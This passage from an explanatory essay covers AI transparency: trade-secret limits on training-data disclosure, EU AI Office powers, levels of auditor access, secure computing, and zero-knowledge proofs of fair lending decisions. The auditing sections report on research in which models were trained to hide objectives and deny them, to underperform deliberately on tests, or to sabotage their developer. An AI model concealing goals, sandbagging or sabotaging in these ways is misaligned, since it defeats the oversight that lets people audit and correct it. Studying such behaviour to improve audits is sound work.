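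The dilemma is sharper for some facts than for others. A rival gains almost nothing from learning that a developer used customers' conversations, while the customers may care a great deal. The same is true of learning whether the developer paid for copyrighted work or when it stopped collecting data. In its motion, xAI objects most strongly to revealing the sources, size, types and purposes of its data. It objects to disclosures about intellectual property and personal information only if the state demands more than a yes or no.

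A law could therefore require clear answers to those questions for each model and allow more secrecy about cleaning methods and rare sources. Sources are the hardest case, because their names are valuable to both authors and competitors. If a developer could wait until a year after release to name its main datasets, it would keep part of its lead. Authors would still learn which datasets it used, though perhaps too late to influence how people used the model.

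## Can a model be checked without publishing its secrets?

A developer can show a regulator or an auditor information that it won't publish. It can even let outsiders check some claims without showing anyone the underlying information. A secret is safer when fewer people see it, but everyone else then has to rely more on whoever did the checking.

| Method | Who outside the developer sees the secret | Who can verify the claim | What everyone else must trust |
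|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to a regulator | Officials, their experts and sometimes another company's lawyers | Officials | The regulator's skill and independence |
| Confidential audit | A small team | The auditor | The auditor's skill and independence, and that the auditor saw enough |
| Secure computing environment | Nobody | The auditor | The auditor, the equipment and the rules on which results may leave |
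| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody | Anyone with the right software | That the developer proved something worth knowing |

### Showing the secret to a regulator

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, obtain access to the models and require corrections. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, the Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" but can fine a company that does not cooperate. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

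The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for source code, weights and any access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logging of what they do with the model. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the past year.

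Article 78 of the AI Act requires the authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code. More people may see these secrets if the Commission proposes a fine, because the accused company has a right to defend itself and the case file may contain other companies' secrets. The Commission can show the unredacted file to a few of the accused company's outside lawyers and experts, who must agree not to pass it on.

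A duty of confidentiality leaves open who decides what counts as a secret. Margoni and King (2026) argue in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* that a public authority should decide, as the EU's highest court required in the Dun & Bradstreet case. A company would have to show that the information meets the legal definition of a trade secret. The authority would then give a reasoned decision that a court could review. Even if the company won, it would have to publish a general description of its data, including details such as the types of source and the languages.

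They also propose requiring companies to file the exact contents of their private datasets with the authority, and creating a public register of anonymised decisions to discourage weak secrecy claims. They expect many such claims about training data to be weak. Anyone can download a large web collection such as Common Crawl, so a developer can hardly call its contents secret. The developer's instructions for choosing pages from the collection are a better candidate for secrecy, as is a specialised dataset such as annotated medical images.

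This would improve on California's SB 53, which lets companies redact trade secrets without requiring anyone to check the redactions. But it is partly a proposal, since the AI Act does not set out such a procedure for the public summaries of training data. Gauci is more pessimistic about Article 78. In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, he says that officials may request only what is strictly necessary, while a company can delay them by asserting secrecy with little evidence. The Commission's July rules partly address this concern by requiring developers to give access to general-purpose models within a set time and without technical obstacles that would impede an evaluation.

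The more serious objection is that the public has to take the regulator's word for what it found. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit overseeing the riskiest models as small, and the supply of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller. It cites a report recommending at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. The shortage could also threaten independence, since many of the people who know these models best have probably worked for the companies that make them. Publishing the reasons for each decision about secrecy would let outsiders judge some of the regulator's work, but not its tests of the model.

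### What an outside auditor needs to see

Developers can also show their secrets to private auditors who promise confidentiality. What an audit can establish depends on how much access the auditor gets.

| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | Send inputs and study the outputs |
| Partial ("grey-box") | Also see some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word |
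| Full ("white-box") | Also read the weights and activations, and run any test on them |
| Contextual ("outside-the-box") | Read training data, source code, internal documents and the developer's own test results |

Papers define the access labels differently. Casper and colleagues' 2024 paper, discussed below, counts retraining the model on new examples (fine-tuning) as white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) puts some fine-tuning under grey-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists custom fine-tuning under outside-the-box access. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor could do with the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* also notes that outsiders can often do no more than query a model, and only if the developer agrees.

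*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that querying a model can reveal faults but cannot rule them out. Auditors cannot try every input, so the result depends on which ones they think of. A developer that knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to make the model fail, instead of guessing. Fine-tuning can reveal harmful abilities that the developer's safety training had only suppressed. Inspecting the training data can also expose problems. Researchers who examined widely used public datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

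Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. An auditor who can only ask it questions might find no cases of this even if some exist. If the auditor could show that the model's activations contain no trace of whether a user is conservative or liberal, that would be much better evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers to users' politics.

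*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that the minimum any audit needs is the ability to query the system. Queries test the system as it would behave in practice, work for any kind of model and put fewer secrets at risk. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, because the right level of access depends on what the auditor wants to find out. The hospitals that tested Epic's sepsis model needed only its scores and their own patients' records. A regulator asking whether a developer trained on private medical files would need someone to inspect the training data.

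Experiments with planted faults are less conclusive. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, each with different access to the model, to find it. Three succeeded. With only four teams, differences in skill could have affected the results as much as differences in access. *AuditBench* also mentions a 2025 exercise in which querying models was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

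For their own, much larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests, and to avoid admitting it. An AI auditor then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every attempt with ten guesses.

The auditor found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% using its best tool, which didn't need the model's internals. In that tool, a second AI wrote many openings for the model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity were less effective. They helped somewhat on the easiest group of models, but did slightly worse on average than chat alone on the models most strongly trained against confessing.

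One model praised the work of Anthropic's researchers but treated everyone else normally. The auditor rarely discovered this through chat, and no internal tool helped. Another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the auditor found the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts on two versions of the model.

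These results don't refute Casper and colleagues, because the experiment did not give the auditor the training data or test every use of the weights. In Anthropic's later auditing game, a tool that turns activations into text did help auditors. But AuditBench shows that access to the weights helps little without good tools and someone who can use them. It also shows that the kind of query matters, and ordinary chatbot customers usually cannot make a model continue plain text or write the user's messages.

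*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a more successful audit, which tested Anthropic's own pre-release methods on five models. A person working with an AI auditor identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and cleared the two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, so the result is weak evidence of whether these methods would catch models that conceal their aims.

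Auditors could leak secrets, but developers already take a similar risk with their employees. Casper and colleagues point out that employees may be the greater risk, because rival companies regularly recruit them. Financial auditors work under confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, and AI auditors could too.

The public also needs to know what the auditor could not examine or publish. An auditor who can see everything but publish only what the developer approves gives the public little reason for confidence. In November 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* sought proposals for "embedded evaluations", in which outsiders get access like an employee's for an extended period. Open questions include who should grade the evaluators, how long a developer may delay a report, and whether the report must say if redactions affect its conclusions.

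### Testing a model without taking it away

An auditor can run tests that use a model's weights without receiving a copy of them. In one arrangement that Casper and colleagues describe, the auditor sends a program to the developer's servers and gets back only the results. The developer can provide a mock model and mock data so that the auditor can write and debug the tests before running them on the real ones. Alternatively, the auditor can work on the developer's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear sites.

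Amsterdam used a simple version of the first arrangement when the city itself ran the journalists' tests of its welfare model. This kept applicants' records private, but the city could see the tests, and the journalists had to trust it to run them properly.

Special processors can address both problems by keeping data encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The developer loads the weights, the auditor loads the tests, and the processor produces a signed record of which program ran. The developer doesn't see the questions, so it cannot train the next model on the answers.

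The auditor then has to trust the processor's manufacturer, and needs other evidence that the developer loaded the same model that its customers use. Results can also leak the developer's secrets. Casper and colleagues warn that certain combinations of weights and activations would let an auditor reconstruct parts of the model. Someone therefore has to decide which results to release, and a developer that decided alone could block an embarrassing test by calling it a security risk. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling such disputes.

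### Proving a decision to each applicant

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A common illustration uses a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind friend who thinks they are identical. The friend hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. Someone who can see the colours is always right. After 20 rounds the chance of guessing correctly every time is less than one in a million, so the friend is convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red.

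A lender can use the same principle, with calculations in place of the balls:

1. Before it takes any applications, the lender computes a short code from its model's weights and publishes it. This code, called a commitment, reveals nothing about the weights, and the lender cannot later find different weights that match it.
2. A woman applies. The lender sends her its decision, an explanation or fairness certificate, and a proof.
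3. Her software checks the proof against the published code. If it passes, she can be almost certain that the committed model produced those results from the details in her application.

Everyone has to check against the same code, or the lender could commit to one model for her and another for her neighbour.

Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, use such proofs to certify that a model treats similar people alike. Let z* be the applicant's ordinary details, such as income and debt, and s* her protected traits, such as sex and race. For a model f, the certificate is based on the largest distance ε for which

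f(z, s) = f(z*, s*) whenever ‖z − z*‖ ≤ ε, for every possible s

This means anyone whose ordinary details are within ε of hers would get the same decision, whatever their sex or race. If the model refuses her but would approve a man with exactly her finances, ε is zero. The certificate gives a cautious estimate of ε, because proving the exact value would take much more computation.

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) does the same for explanations from LIME. The lender commits to the settings as well as the model. The lender and the applicant each supply a random number, and the two numbers together determine the altered copies of her application that LIME uses. So the lender can't pick copies that make its model look good, or explain the decision with a different model from the one that made it.

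### How much the proofs cost

These proofs are already practical for some lenders. On a standard set of German credit records, generating a FairProof certificate took an average of 1.17 minutes on one ordinary processor, and the file was 43.5 kilobytes. At that speed, a lender with 1,000 applicants a day would need about 20 hours of computing. An ExpProof explanation of a neural network's decision took at most 1.5 minutes to prove and 0.12 seconds to check.

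Both systems cover only certain kinds of model. FairProof works on networks in which every unit connects to all units in the next layer, and the ExpProof team tested networks of that kind and collections of decision trees. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) instead proves a limit on the unfairness of a whole model, and has done so for a model with 47 million parameters.

Language models are far larger. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested an earlier system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. It also proposes a faster check, but its proofs include some of the model's weights. *Sable* (2026) handles 32 billion parameters on a single graphics processor, but its developers have not yet built the part that would keep the weights secret.

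| System | What it proves | Parameters | Time to generate a proof | Keeps the weights secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairZK | A limit on a model's unfairness | 47 million | 343 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLM | That a model produced an output | 7 billion | 388 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | That a model produced an output | 32 billion | 92 seconds, after about 24 minutes of one-time setup | Not yet |

The teams used different equipment and tasks, so the times are not directly comparable. Even 92 seconds is a long time for a chatbot that answers millions of questions a day. A company could instead prove only a random sample of its answers, or only those someone disputes.

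### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof shows that the lender did a calculation correctly, but not that it was the right calculation. FairProof depends on someone choosing how to measure similarity between applicants. Yadav and colleagues ignore protected traits and give every other detail equal weight, so a postcode counts like any other difference between applicants. The lender that refused 280 creditworthy people because of their postcodes could give each of them a valid certificate. The certificates would correctly show that race made no direct difference, without showing that the model refused one group three times as often as the other.

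ExpProof similarly proves that the lender ran LIME correctly, not that LIME's explanation is faithful. A lender could commit to a model designed to fool LIME, like the one Slack and Hilgard's team built, and every misleading explanation would come with a valid proof. A proof also doesn't show that the facts in an application are true. If the lender has attributed someone else's debt to the applicant, she will get a valid proof of a decision based on that mistake.

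Neither system checks how the lender trained its model. Proofs of training could help, but they are at an earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long such proofs would take for language models with up to 13 billion parameters by adding up the times for separate operations on artificial data, not by proving a complete training run.

Such a proof could show that a lender trained its model on exactly the records it had committed to. The proof would be equally valid if the lender had left out everyone with less than two years at one address before committing to the records. Someone would still have to look at the records, or at an honest description of them, to notice who was missing.
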